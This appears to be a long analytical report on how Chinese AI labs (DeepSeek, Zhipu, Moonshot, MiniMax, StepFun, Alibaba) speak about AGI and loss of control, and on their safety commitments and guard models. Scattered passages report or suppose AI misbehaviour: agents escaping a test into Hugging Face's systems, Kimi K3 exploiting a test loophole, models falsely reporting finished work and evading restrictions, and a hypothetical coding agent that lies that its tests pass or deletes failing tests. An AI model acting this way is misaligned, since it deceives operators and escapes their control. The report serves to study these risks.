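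It does not reach step 4, because DeepSeek has so far promised a sacrifice but not made one. By contrast, 刘 notes that by then OpenAI had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January. DeepSeek's announced conditions apply when a model is about to be released to the public. But Liang's staircase leads to a model that helps build its successor inside the company, perhaps long before any release, and the conditions would not catch a failure at that stage. DeepSeek does say that its framework covers a model's whole life, so the full internal policy may go further than the summary.

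*DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article on the news site Guancha, reports that DeepSeek had taken the document off its website by 4 December, but gives no reason. Readers then had to rely on copies that others had saved. DeepSeek may have been correcting a draft, disliked the headlines asking whether it was abandoning open source, or been told to wait. If the policy returns with loss of control still in it, the placing at step 3 is secure. If DeepSeek drops that danger or never republishes the document, we will know only that it was willing to name the danger publicly for about a day in December 2026.

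DeepSeek may have been thinking of European regulators, since the term "systemic risk" and the list of four dangers closely match the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI. Chinese pressure was rising too. In November China's top economic planner said it was speeding up new safety standards and ethical guidelines for AI developers, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. But DeepSeek had already commissioned an outside assessment of V4-Pro from Concordia AI, which published the results on 25 November. The Korea Times also mentions a DeepSeek paper, with Liang as a co-author, warning that the behaviour of agents can be "untrustworthy". DeepSeek would not have needed that paper if it only wanted to satisfy a regulator.

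### Zhipu's plans for its money

The two prominent leaders of Zhipu, or Z.ai, are Zhang Peng, its chief executive, and Tang Jie, the Tsinghua computer scientist whose research group the company grew out of. Zhipu's most concrete statement about AGI in 2026 was its plan to spend the proceeds of its share listing on it. The plan came after the company's latest model had narrowed the gap with the best American ones.

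A listing plan is written for regulators and potential shareholders. It shows that AGI is more than a slogan for Zhipu, since a company that tells shareholders how it will spend their money can expect them to check. The plan mentions no danger of any kind, so it is at step 0. The warnings in Semafor's report came from outside researchers, including an MIT scientist who said that "AI doesn't need a Chernobyl moment". They feared that competition without cooperation could lead to cyber catastrophe for both superpowers.

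Zhipu's conduct provides a little more evidence. Ding and Anderson report that before Zhipu released the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it carried out security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems. China's Ministry of Commerce proposed its export ban on AI tools for cyberattack only in October, so the proposal cannot explain the reviews. But Zhipu was addressing the danger that hackers would use the model, which is misuse, so its conduct belongs at step 1.

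Zhipu's plans and its handling of GLM-5.3 put it at step 1, and the security review is the deciding evidence. This placing is less firm than DeepSeek's because Zhipu has answered an outside grader's survey, written a risk management framework with Concordia AI, and signed the Seoul commitments of May 2024, in which developers promised to set limits for severe risks. Depending on their clauses, those texts could raise it to step 2 or 3. They are weaker evidence of what Zhang and Tang themselves fear, though, because governments, graders or a partner organisation helped choose the words. A lecture in which either man discussed how to align a system smarter than its makers would count as step 2, or step 3 if he applied the problem to the next GLM model.

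### Whether their silence means anything

One could object that these companies rarely speak publicly, so giving few interviews doesn't prove indifference. DeepSeek has certainly been quiet. RTHK reported that between January and November 2025, neither Liang nor the company commented publicly on its sudden fame, and both stayed away from China's major technology conferences. The government had meanwhile made DeepSeek a symbol of resistance to American sanctions, so any careless remark from its founder could have become a political issue.

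In two long interviews and four hours with investors, Liang discussed AGI's definition, its stages, its economics and the kind of company that could build it. He has also described how machines will build their own successors, so his silence on the dangers suggests that he did not think them worth raising.

People in prominent positions in China could voice concern about loss of control. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that campaigns for a halt to superintelligence, collected Chinese statements on the subject in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). China's ambassador to the United Nations said in 2023 that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse". Andrew Yao, one of the country's leading computer scientists, warned in 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people. In July 2026 Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai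 that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". MIRI chose its quotations to show that China would cooperate, so they do not measure how common the worry is.

A chief executive is in a more delicate position than a president or a professor, however. When Xi speaks of losing control, he is arguing for regulation and international rules. If Liang did so, he would be admitting a risk in his own product and might appear to side with the Americans. When Anthropic's Dario Amodei and others called for a slowdown in September 2026, Beijing and the official press portrayed the proposals as attempts to contain China, according to ABC Color. Political caution therefore probably explains some of the silence, especially in that month. It explains less of what Liang left out behind closed doors in May.

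Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, has suggested a simpler explanation. He wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that American companies were debating, and said that Chinese developers may have to speed up before they could "also feel the risks". The Korea Times thought this an unhelpful turn in the debate, and it is perverse to advise companies to hurry towards a danger in order to believe in it. Still, Xu's explanation fits DeepSeek rather well. Liang told his investors that the company was between six months and two years behind the United States, with about a twentieth of the computing power. If he thinks that others will meet the problem first, he has less reason to dwell on it.

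The timing of DeepSeek's policy supports this explanation. The company wrote its strictest rule for models that equal the best in the world, which suggests it expected to build one. By then the Chinese government had drawn attention to the process that Liang had described cheerfully. In a new version of its AI safety framework, released in September, the government warned of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and asked whether this could go beyond human control. DeepSeek may have begun to worry because its models were getting better, or because officials had made the worry respectable. Its brief publication of the policy is compatible with either reason.

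## What Moonshot, MiniMax and StepFun say about AGI and its dangers

DeepSeek eventually put its concern about loss of control into a written policy. The founders of Moonshot, MiniMax and StepFun have discussed AGI mainly in speeches and interviews, where they don't have to mention risk. The record is fullest for Moonshot and thinnest for StepFun, so we can place Moonshot on the concern scale with more confidence than the other two.

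### Moonshot's open-ended AGI

In February 2024 Yang Zhilin told an interviewer that Moonshot would combine OpenAI's "technology idealism" with ByteDance's "business philosophy". ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*, which translates the interview, begins by listing its main topics, including competing with OpenAI, pursuing AGI, finding enough data and leading a company. Safety is not on the list, although OpenAI's founders had given the danger of AGI as a main reason for their idealism.

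Yang sees AGI as a direction with no finish line, according to *Yang Zhilin's Agent Playbook*, the AI Corner newsletter's summary of a 90-minute interview. In the translated *Interviews with Moonshot AI's CEO Yang Zhilin*, he divides AGI technology into three layers. The first combines next-token prediction, in which a model learns by guessing the next fragment of a text, with the scaling law, the finding that models improve predictably as they grow and train on more data. Every company has that layer, so Yang sought an advantage in long context, the ability to take in a great deal of text at once. He expected that a model able to read a user's whole history would suit that user without further training.

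By 2026 he was presenting the route as a problem of efficiency. On 10 January, at AGI-Next, a Beijing conference hosted by Tsinghua University and Zhipu, he argued that models must learn more from each fragment of text and handle longer contexts, and that the two together would produce stronger agents. According to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, his team had used a new training method to double how much a model learns from each fragment, and its Kimi K2 model could take 200 to 300 steps with software tools. In March he repeated Moonshot's line about turning energy into intelligence at the Zhongguancun Forum, also in Beijing. Huanqiu (2026), in *2026中关村论坛*, reports that he named another source of efficiency, swarms of agents that work together.

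### Yang's answer to fear

In his AGI-Next talk, Yang also came closer to remarking on catastrophe than either of the other two founders has. He quoted a conversation with Kimi, Moonshot's chatbot, about why people should keep developing AGI. Kimi answered that giving up AGI would mean giving up the upper bound of human civilisation, and that fear must not halt progress.

Yang's answer shows he knows that other people have this fear. But ChinaTalk published only a summary of this talk, without identifying the fear, so he could have meant loss of control or mass unemployment. Even if he meant loss of control, he raised it only to reject it as a reason for stopping. It is also a little odd to take reassurance about this from Kimi, which Moonshot trained.

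Yang's argument is a serious one against abandoning AGI for ever, which would mean giving up enormous benefits if AGI could cure diseases and end poverty. It is much weaker against delay, and few people who worry about AGI propose a permanent ban. Taking ten years longer to build AGI safely would preserve nearly all of civilisation's upper bound, and could prevent a loss of control in which civilisation may lose everything. Anthropic's founders also decided to build a technology that frightened them, but Anthropic went on to explain what it feared and how it planned to study the problem, which Yang did not do, at least in the summary.

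### What Moonshot's technicians said

Some of Yang's staff were blunter. A group of British and American writers on AI visited Moonshot and other Chinese labs in the spring of 2026. *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, published in the China Media Project's newsletter China Chatbot, reports that technicians at Moonshot called AI safety research "overrated" and saw little need to study the dangers of superintelligence because their startup had so little computing power. One worried more about the job market than about existential risk, and said AGI would have arrived once a model could do his job as well as he did.

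This evidence has limits. The visitors met only a few people at each company, and China Chatbot warns that its sources were trying hard to make a good impression. A Chinese engineer may also feel safer talking to foreign writers about losing his job than about the end of humanity. But someone trying to impress Western visitors would be unlikely to call safety research overrated, so that opinion was probably sincere.

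The technician's job is to build AI models, so his definition implies, perhaps unintentionally, that AGI arrives when a model can build models. Liang Wenfeng described the same self-improvement to DeepSeek's investors, but the technician apparently saw it as a threat to his salary.

The argument from scarce computing power is reasonable up to a point. A company with few chips has to choose its research carefully, and may leave superintelligence to richer labs that will reach it sooner. But Yang's whole programme aims to get round the shortage. At AGI-Next he presented an experimental design that ran six to ten times faster than the usual one on long tasks. If his research succeeds, the shortage will keep Moonshot from building dangerous models for less time than his technicians suppose.

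Agents can also misbehave long before they are superintelligent. At another stop on the same trip, a developer whose company China Chatbot does not name said that the main difficulty in training agents was stopping them from hacking websites. The developer's team had written its own safety framework and had also drawn on the work of METR, an American institute that tests AI systems. Moonshot's Kimi K3 model also exploited a loophole in the closed environment of a cybersecurity test, according to an American security firm cited by The Korea Times.

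### Moonshot on misuse

Moonshot has spoken more clearly about misuse. In September 2026, after outside testers got two Kimi models to discuss biological weapons and killings, the company told the BBC that it welcomed independent assessment, the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reported. In late October it said it had made Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking because it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

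Moonshot filtered both the model's training text and its trial-and-error exercises, but kept general programming skills. On the company's own test, which no outsider has verified, the model was still better at hacking than the previous Kimi. This is consistent with Moonshot's promise, which was only to stay behind the most capable systems in the world. As those systems improve, the promise will permit more dangerous Kimi models. DeepSeek's policy also uses the world's best models as its reference point, but it covers loss of control as well as hacking.

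China proposed an export ban on AI hacking tools only a week before Moonshot's announcement. The proposal may have affected what the company chose to advertise, but it is unlikely to have prompted the data filtering, which Moonshot had to do before training the model.

Weaker hacking skills also reduce the risk of loss of control, because a model that can't find holes in software will have more trouble getting out of a closed test. Moonshot could have given this as a second reason, especially after the incident with Kimi K3, but its published explanation covered only what other people might do with the weights.

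Moonshot as a whole is therefore at step 1. Yang's remark about fear could reach step 2 only if the full talk shows that he had loss of control in mind and took it seriously. The technicians also knew of the danger, but the scale measures concern rather than knowledge, and they mentioned the danger to explain why they were not working on it.

### MiniMax's engineering problem

Yan Junjie, the founder of MiniMax, gave his best-known speech on AGI in July 2025 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. He said that AGI was inevitable and that AI would become accessible to everyone. The speech was titled "Everyone's AI", which Yan called the belief that had guided him for 15 years, since his time as one of the first doctoral students in China to specialise in deep learning (MiniMax, 2025). TMTPOST's *AI Will Become More Accessible, and AGI Is Inevitable, Says MiniMax CEO* (2025)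 reports that he expected wide access because different models would have different strengths, many of them would work together, and open models were already approaching the best closed ones.

In the 2015 email that led to OpenAI, Sam Altman also believed that nobody could stop AGI. For him, this raised the question of who should build it. Yan, like Liang, answers that many companies will build it and everyone will use it. This would prevent a monopoly but would not make any of the systems easier to control.

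MiniMax's view of intelligence as an engineering problem may explain why its founder sounds so untroubled, since engineers expect to find faults by testing and then fix them. When the company registered in Shanghai in December 2021, few people in Chinese AI circles believed in AGI that could handle images and sound as well as text. According to Turing Post, the founding team was united by the conviction that they could break intelligence down and optimise it.

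Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, argued explicitly for this optimism at a forum in Hong Kong in December 2026. He said that AI is an engineering system that people build, not an uncontrollable natural force. He compared it to civil aviation, which has strict safety rules and keeps innovating, and called for mandatory incident reporting. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) covers the forum.

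The comparison with aircraft holds as long as faults show up in tests. Unlike an aircraft, an AI system might behave better when it can tell it is being tested. DeepSeek had this problem in mind when it distinguished models that can deceive people from models that are also inclined to. An engineering attitude is compatible with worrying about loss of control, but it makes the worry easy to overlook.

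Olive Song, a researcher at MiniMax, has spoken publicly about alignment, but only in the ordinary sense of making coding models safe and productive. Web Directions' *Intelligence with Everyone* summarises a talk and an interview in which she also stressed the need to evaluate open-weight models rigorously for ability and safety, both inside and outside the company. Without this kind of alignment, a coding agent may "fix" a failing program by deleting the test it fails. In the summary, Song does not name this or any other danger. MiniMax is at step 1 mainly because of her remarks, since Yan's speech alone would put it at step 0.

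Song also said that the definition of AGI will be clear only once someone has achieved it. Yang gave no finish line for AGI either, so neither company has described a point at which AGI would call for special precautions. A lab can set safety limits without defining AGI, by testing for particular abilities such as hacking, so the vagueness is not a failure in itself. But it means the founders' forecasts have no practical consequence for safety. Xue Lan of Tsinghua, who moderated the Hong Kong forum, warned that leading companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. This problem is greater for a company that expects to recognise AGI only after building it.

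### StepFun's route through a world model

Jiang Daxin of StepFun (called StepAI in some English reports) has described the most orderly route to AGI of the three. In a May 2025 interview reported by Zhang (2025) on the business site TMTPOST, he said a single model should first learn both to understand and to generate several kinds of material. For example, a model that recognises a falling cup in a video should also be able to generate the next few seconds. He said this ability leads to a world model, which can predict how its surroundings will change, and then to AGI and capable agents.

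"We have no fear," Jiang said in the same interview, and added that the path to AGI was clearer than ever. This is weak evidence of his views on catastrophe, because he was about to release a new model in a crowded market and was most likely talking about his company's prospects.

Jiang said more in his speech at the Bund Summit in September 2025. He predicted that agents would work for longer, move from computers into the physical world, and progress from learning by experience to evolving by themselves. TMTPOST's *StepAI CEO Predicts Three Major Trends for AI Agents' Future* (2025) reports that they would work longer without human intervention, which would extend the productive time of companies and individuals. On self-evolution, Jiang argued that data from people are limited and biased, and that a system that learns only from such data can't surpass human intelligence. According to GMT8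 Press' *Intelligent entities will present three major development trends in the future* (2025), he expected agents to learn from their interactions with their environment instead.

Jiang evidently wants a system that surpasses people, though he doesn't formally define AGI. Several changes he lists as progress would make such a system harder to control. An agent that works for days without intervention gives its supervisors fewer chances to notice a mistake. One that learns from its environment may discover strategies that no person taught it, including bad ones. One that operates in a warehouse or on a road could do physical harm before anyone stopped it.

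Jiang may still be right about the technology. Liang gave a similar list, although he put robots at the end, and many Western researchers expect the same developments. Those researchers would usually add some account of how people will keep checking the agents. Jiang's reported remarks contain none, which puts them at step 0.

This placement could easily change because it rests on short English reports from 2025. The only search on StepFun was in English and covered its route to AGI, not its statements about danger. The Chinese press may well have quoted Jiang on safety, and StepFun's own documents may discuss it.

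### The calls for a slower pace

All three founders had reason to speak about AI's dangers in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, the American company that hosts models from Moonshot and many other Chinese labs. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the leading developers to slow down, and Altman agreed.

Chinese companies showed little interest in the proposal. NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month* cites a Nikkei Asia report that Chinese developers had released 16 models in a single month, led by DeepSeek and Xiaomi. The only developer the article cites against the proposal is the DeepSeek engineer who feared Anthropic more than AI. Searches of English-language news found no reply from Yang or Moonshot to either the break-in or Amodei. Moonshot's statement about hacking in October came after both but did not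 directly address either. The searches did not cover MiniMax or StepFun, or Chinese-language sources for any of the three companies, so Yan and Jiang may have responded.

Moonshot and MiniMax had particular reason to distrust the proposal, because in February 2026 Anthropic had accused them and DeepSeek of using fraudulent accounts to train their models on Claude's answers. A founder who then endorsed Amodei's plan would have publicly sided with his company's accuser and contradicted Beijing.

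A person can reject the slowdown and still take loss of control seriously, as Gao Wen, who directs a large state laboratory in Shenzhen, did at the Hong Kong forum. He said that "development is paramount" and that no single worry should lead regulators to curb progress. But he also said that any restrictions should target systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Those words would be at step 2, and a founder could repeat them without agreeing with Amodei about anything. Kanchwala does not quote anyone from Moonshot, MiniMax or StepFun.

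China Chatbot had already questioned how far statements by senior scientists such as Gao represent the businesses that drive the technology. The evidence from Moonshot supports this doubt. Chinese academics discuss loss of control at public forums, while the Moonshot staff who met the visitors talked about jobs and a shortage of chips.

### Whether MiniMax's signature made a difference

MiniMax is the only one of the three to have signed the Seoul commitments, but it talks about AGI in much the same way as the other two. Yan's speech, like Jiang's, does not discuss dangers. Song's remarks on alignment and evaluation go a little further than anything from StepFun but are vaguer than Moonshot's statement on hacking. Moonshot has been the most specific of the three about a danger of its own models.

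Signing an international pledge may still have changed MiniMax's internal work in ways that speeches would not reveal. The people who sign such pledges often don't write the keynotes, and a showcase in Shanghai is a poor place to discuss thresholds for severe risk. MiniMax's prospectus, written for investors and regulators, was a better place to discuss them.

The three companies mostly mention dangers that customers and governments already ask about. Moonshot's statements concern misuse, and its technician talked about jobs. The searches found no one at any of the companies speaking about privacy or forbidden content, but they surely missed something, since Chinese law requires all three to work on both. The searches also did not cover the companies' user policies, but such policies mostly tell customers what they may not do with a model, so even a strict one would usually be at step 1.

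## Alibaba's superintelligence roadmap and its safety work

Alibaba has a more ambitious goal than the startups and more visible safety work. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu (Wu Yongming), wants to build superintelligence, while its Qwen team makes software that screens what people ask AI models and what the models answer. Alibaba's place on the concern scale depends largely on whether this screening is related to its pursuit of superintelligence.

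### Wu's stages

Wu announced the goal on 24 September 2025 in Hangzhou at the Apsara conference, Alibaba Cloud's annual event for developers and customers. According to KrASIA's *Alibaba Cloud lays out vision for artificial superintelligence at Apsara Conference 2025* (2025), he told the 2024 conference that generative AI's greatest potential lay in "taking over the digital world and transforming the physical one", rather than in building another popular phone app. ChinaTalk (2025) called the 2025 speech the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously preached superintelligence.

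In the full English transcript, Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025), Wu describes AGI as a system with human-like general cognitive abilities. He says that it now appears inevitable and that its purpose is to free people from 80 per cent of their routine work. He regards AGI as a beginning, because AI will then surpass human cognition and improve itself. He expects the resulting superintelligence to solve problems in medicine, energy and climate, and to make interstellar travel possible.

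Wu divides the route into three stages. In "emergence of intelligence", models learn from text people have put online until they can converse and reason. In "autonomous action", which he thought the industry had reached by 2025, people set the goals and models use tools to achieve them. He considers programming the key skill, since an agent that can write its own software can in theory take on any problem. He says agents and robots may one day outnumber people.

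The last stage is "self-iteration", in which AI surpasses people. Wu says this requires raw data from the physical world, because models have so far learned mostly from human summaries. He argues that a model that sees only customer surveys can't design a much better car than people can, but one with all the data from the vehicle might. He also says models must learn by themselves, and that they will build their own training infrastructure, improve their data and upgrade their architectures. "Every interaction will act as fine-tuning," Wu says, so a model will keep changing as people use it. He expects technology to advance faster than anyone can imagine once AI has passed this "singularity".

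### What Wu left out

Wu does not mention loss of control, alignment, misuse or safety in the speech. He mentions privacy once, as a weakness of the current way of connecting to models. He also says self-improving models will "correct biases", but he seems to mean errors that make them perform worse. He comes closest to discussing loss of control when he asks how people will coexist with an intelligence greater than their own. "We are optimistic about the future," he answers, and describes programmers who give one instruction and have a working system by morning.

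Wu was speaking at a conference for cloud customers, which partly explains why he didn't discuss alignment. But he brought up coexistence with AI himself, and he could have said in one sentence that it might be difficult. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot at least acknowledged that other people are afraid of AGI.

The omission matters most at the self-iteration stage. During autonomous action, people choose the goals, but Wu doesn't say who will choose them or check the results once models are redesigning themselves. Developers normally release the version of a model that they tested. If every conversation changes the model's parameters, it may later behave differently from the version that passed the tests. Wu also wanted models to run on all kinds of devices and update themselves there, and he promised to keep Qwen open. Alibaba would have no way to correct a copy that changed for the worse on someone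 else's computer.

Wu may not see this problem because he thinks of intelligence as a utility. He calls tokens, the small units of text that models process, "the electricity of the future". He also talks a great deal about capacity, much as electricity suppliers worry about shortages and prices. But he expects his models to redesign themselves, which power stations do not do.

He described the stages again on 7 November 2025, Zhang (2025) reports, at the Wuzhen conference where DeepSeek's Chen Deli spoke about job losses.

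### The money and the 2026 conference

Wu's 2025 speech came with a three-year plan to spend 380 billion yuan (about 52 billion dollars) on AI infrastructure, and a promise to spend more later. He expected Alibaba Cloud's data centres to use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022. He set aside none of the money for safety research. In August 2026 Alibaba raised about 10.2 billion dollars by selling new shares in Hong Kong, according to UDN's *與輝達競爭！阿里發布號稱性能最強AI晶片「真武V900 」* (2026).

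At the next Apsara conference, on 22 September 2026, Wu announced a target of more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2032. He estimated that machines do less than 3 per cent as much thinking as humanity and predicted that they would eventually do 1,000 times as much, or about 99.9 per cent of all thinking. Lianhe Zaobao's *阿里CEO：未来机器会承担99.9%的思考工作* (2026) reports that Wu did not see this as replacing human intelligence. He compared it to the camera, which freed painters from having to produce likenesses and helped give rise to Impressionism.

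At Wu's ratio, if checking a piece of thinking takes as long as doing it, all of humanity working full time could check only about a thousandth of what the machines produced. Other software would have to do nearly all the checking. Safety tools would be as necessary to Wu's plan as chips and data centres, but he named only models, chips and cloud computing as its foundations.

Alibaba also announced that it had begun recursive self-improvement. In a press release carried by Vietnam Investment Review, *Alibaba targets 10 trillion parameters with next-generation Qwen 4 model* (2026), the company said that its Qwen3.8-Max model had completed 33 cycles of improvement in a month of fully automated runs. In each cycle, the model looked for its own weaknesses, designed experiments, made training data and evaluated the results. The model's score on an index by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares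 AI models, rose from 40 to 45. In a separate experiment, the model worked on part of a chip for more than 60 hours and reduced that part's area by 42 per cent.

These are Alibaba's own claims, and other training techniques also contributed to the five-point gain. Accounts differ on how much people took part. *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事* (李, 2026) describes "zero" human participation, while *Alibaba deepens AI push with new chip, bigger model; shares jump 5%* (Khaleej Times, 2026) quotes Wu's team as having made "meaningful" progress with limited human involvement. The difference matters because even one engineer reviewing each cycle could stop the process.

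Mistakes can accumulate in an automated process like this. If a model records that an experiment succeeded when it never ran, the next cycle builds on a false result. Alibaba had some protection against this, because an outside index would probably show that the model hadn't really improved. But such an index measures ability, so it would not show whether 33 rounds of training had made a model more inclined to hide its mistakes.

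Wu did use the word "align" (对齐) in his 2026 speech. 李 reports that he wanted AI to understand voices, pictures, expressions and movements as people do, and to align with human culture, taste and values. He was introducing models that speak, draw and make music, so he mainly meant AI that suits its users, which could still resist correction.

UDN's report on Alibaba's plans mentions Amodei's call ten days earlier for a slower pace, but quotes no reply from Wu. Investors evidently liked the plans, since Alibaba's shares rose 5 per cent that day.

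### How a guard model works

Alibaba released its best-known safety product, Qwen3Guard, in the same week as Wu's 2025 roadmap. McGuinness's *Qwen Goes to the Max* lists it among that week's releases and describes it as the Qwen team's first guardrail model. Guardrail models classify text, and chatbot operators use them to screen conversations.

The process usually works as follows:

1. A user sends a prompt, and the guard model labels it before the chatbot replies. Qwen3Guard has a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe.
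2. The operator's settings determine what happens next. In Qwen3Guard's strict mode, controversial text counts as unsafe. In its loose mode, it counts as safe.
3. If the prompt passes, the chatbot writes an answer, and the guard model labels that too.
4. The user sees the answer if it passes. Otherwise the operator can replace it with a refusal.

If someone asks for a program that locks a hospital's files until the hospital pays a ransom, the guard model should label the prompt unsafe, and the chatbot never receives it. A more careful criminal might ask for a "backup tool" that encrypts every file and deletes the originals. That prompt might pass, but the guard model could still detect the malware when it checks the finished program.

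Researchers usually measure such classifiers with the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of flagged texts that are harmful, and recall, the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), usually shown out of 100. A guard model that catches 78 of 100 harmful answers and wrongly flags 22 harmless ones has an F1 of 78.

Alibaba's guardrail model Qwen3Guard scores higher than Nvidia's and Meta's on answers in many languages, according to *OpenGuardrails* (2025), which presents another guardrail platform. Qwen3Guard's four-billion-parameter version averages 78.1, compared with 69.5 for Nvidia's NemoGuard and 53.4 for Meta's much larger LlamaGuard4. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) claims the best results on 8 of 14 public English tests, but its averages use whichever mode did better on each test. An operator has to choose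 a mode in advance and should expect slightly worse results.

The guard model is good at recognising harmful text. Suppose a company asks a coding agent to fix a fault in its payroll software and run the tests. The agent changes a few lines and fails to get the tests running, but reports, "The fault is fixed and all 40 tests pass." The guard model labels both the request and the report safe because neither contains harmful text, and nothing in the wording shows that the report is false. To catch the lie, the company would need a program that compares the report with a record of the agent's actions, which would show that no tests ran.

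The example is realistic. The Indian newspaper Mint mentions controlled experiments in which models from Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek falsely claimed to have finished tasks and tried to get around restrictions. The payroll case is much more relevant to loss of control than the ransom case, because an operator who can't trust an agent's reports doesn't know when to step in. Qwen3Guard can help a great deal with people who misuse a model, but very little with a model that misleads its operators.

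### Principles and teams

Mint also reports that Alibaba's principles for governing its AI include reliability, safety, privacy protection and human oversight. Human oversight is the most relevant to loss of control, but Mint does not explain what Alibaba requires in practice. It could mean that someone can stop any agent at any time, or only that staff deal with complaints. However, when Alibaba announced Qwen3.8-Max, it praised the model for "operating independently over extended periods without human intervention".

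According to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a comparison of nine developers by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, Alibaba's Qwen team works on the safety of the models themselves, and a separate security team provides another layer of protection. This makes sense for misuse, since a security team can deal with attackers who get past a model's refusals.

It is less clear who would deal with a model that misbehaved during a month of automated training. The Qwen team would presumably notice first, but it also wants the experiment to succeed. The security team would be more independent, but would need the authority to stop the run. Alibaba Cloud had published neither a full safety framework nor an explanation of its governance, and the Future of Life Institute recommended that it publish both. Without them, outsiders can't tell who would decide whether to stop a run.

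The institute gave Alibaba Cloud an overall grade of D- but found it more open than its peers about misalignment propensity, meaning how inclined its models are to act against their developers' intentions. This is the strongest sign in Alibaba's record that someone there is studying problems that originate in the model. The institute's summary does not include how often the models misbehaved or whether Alibaba delayed or changed a product because of the results. The institute stopped collecting evidence in early June 2026, before Alibaba announced its self-improvement experiment.

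### Qwen4-Max

Alibaba put more emphasis on safety when it launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026. Singh (2026) reports in *Alibaba says Qwen4-Max cuts task costs by 60%, boosts cyber safeguards* that the company removed material on attacking computer systems from the training data but kept material on defending them. It also trained the model to write more secure software and to resist requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

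Alibaba said that its internal tests had found no evidence of significant high-risk capabilities. Kiến Thức's *Alibaba phát hành rộng rãi mô hình AI Qwen4-Max* specifies that they found no evidence that the model would greatly increase a user's ability to carry out dangerous tasks, which is a test for misuse. Even so, Alibaba disclosed more than is usual in China. Kiến Thức cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found that leading Chinese developers had published safety results for only 3.6 per cent of 857 models.

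At the same launch, Alibaba promoted the model's ability to work unsupervised for long periods, saying that Qwen4-Max had worked continuously for 48 hours to discover a coolant for computer chips, according to Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model*. But the safeguards in the announcement concerned the user's intentions, not the agent's.

Keeping the weights closed gives Alibaba more control over the model, because it can still filter or withdraw it. Only a few months earlier, Alibaba had promised to release the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.8-Max takes on long-horizon AI tasks with 2.4 trillion parameters*. Smaller Qwen4 models will still be open, and Alibaba has not presented the closure as a precaution against loss of control.

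### Whether the roadmap and the safety work meet

Wu does not mention Qwen3Guard in his 2025 speech, though it was released within days of the speech. Reports on the 2026 conference describe self-improvement and larger models without mentioning safeguards, and the Qwen4-Max safeguards have no stated connection to superintelligence. Alibaba's full principles may include more than Mint's short account of them. But in the statements reviewed here, Alibaba does not set a condition that self-improvement must meet before it continues, or explain what guard models are for once models surpass people.

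Changes in the Qwen team's leadership in 2026 do not seem to have altered the roadmap. In September Liu Dayiheng, who headed the team's large language model project, presented plans for Qwen 4, 4.5 and 5 and progress on self-improvement, according to the Indonesian report *Alibaba Bangun Ekosistem AI dari Cip hingga Pusat Data untuk Kejar Superinteligensi* (2026). The plans had become more concrete since Wu's speech a year earlier. The effect of the leadership changes on safety work is unknown. Alibaba continued to add safeguards against misuse, as in Qwen4-Max, but these are not evidence of whether the new leaders put more or fewer people on misalignment.

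Wu's speeches are at step 0 on the concern scale and Alibaba's safeguards are at step 1, which fits the company as a whole best. Its openness about misalignment could justify step 2 if its research connects misaligned behaviour to loss of control, and the industry commitments it signed in December 2024 might strengthen that case. To reach step 3, Alibaba would have to apply the concern to its own roadmap, for example by saying what model behaviour during automated training would lead it to stop the run.

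## Safety commitments the labs have and have not signed

Two safety pledges could change the companies' positions on the concern scale. Companies from several countries made the first at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and 17 Chinese companies signed the second that December. Zhipu and MiniMax signed both, Alibaba and DeepSeek signed only the Chinese pledge, and Moonshot and StepFun signed neither.

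### The promises made in Seoul

On the opening day of the Seoul summit, the UK government announced that 16 AI companies had agreed to a common set of commitments. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, quote the central ones. A company that signs promises to:

1. assess the risks of its most advanced models before releasing them and, "as appropriate", before and during training;
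2. set thresholds beyond which it would consider a severe risk intolerable;
3. set out in advance what it will do if a model reaches a threshold;
4. neither develop nor deploy a model at all if it cannot keep the risks below the thresholds;
5. publish all this in a safety framework before the next summit, which France held in February 2025.

Suppose a developer decides that a model must never be able to copy itself to an outside server and keep running there. Halfway through training, testers find that the model does this in one of 20 trials. The developer must then follow its published procedure, perhaps by retraining the model or tightening security around it. If nothing works, it has promised to abandon the model, however much it has spent.

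The fourth promise is strong, but each company sets its own thresholds and could set them too high for any model to reach. The clauses on thresholds also refer only to "severe risks" and do not mention loss of control. A company could keep the promise with a framework that covers only biological weapons and hacking, so signing alone does not lift it above step 1. Its place depends on which dangers it later includes in its framework. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI have both set thresholds for models that can do AI research or improve themselves. Liang Wenfeng and Eddie Wu describe the same ability as the next stage of progress.

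Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original 16 signatories. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, reports that the organisers had approached Chinese companies before the summit, and he does not think the others necessarily stayed away for lack of interest. On 7 February 2025 the British government added more companies to its list, including several from China (MLex, 2025). The list now has 20 companies, and Zhang and colleagues count three Chinese ones among them: Zhipu, MiniMax and the Beijing startup 01.AI. By that count, DeepSeek, Moonshot, StepFun and Alibaba have not signed.

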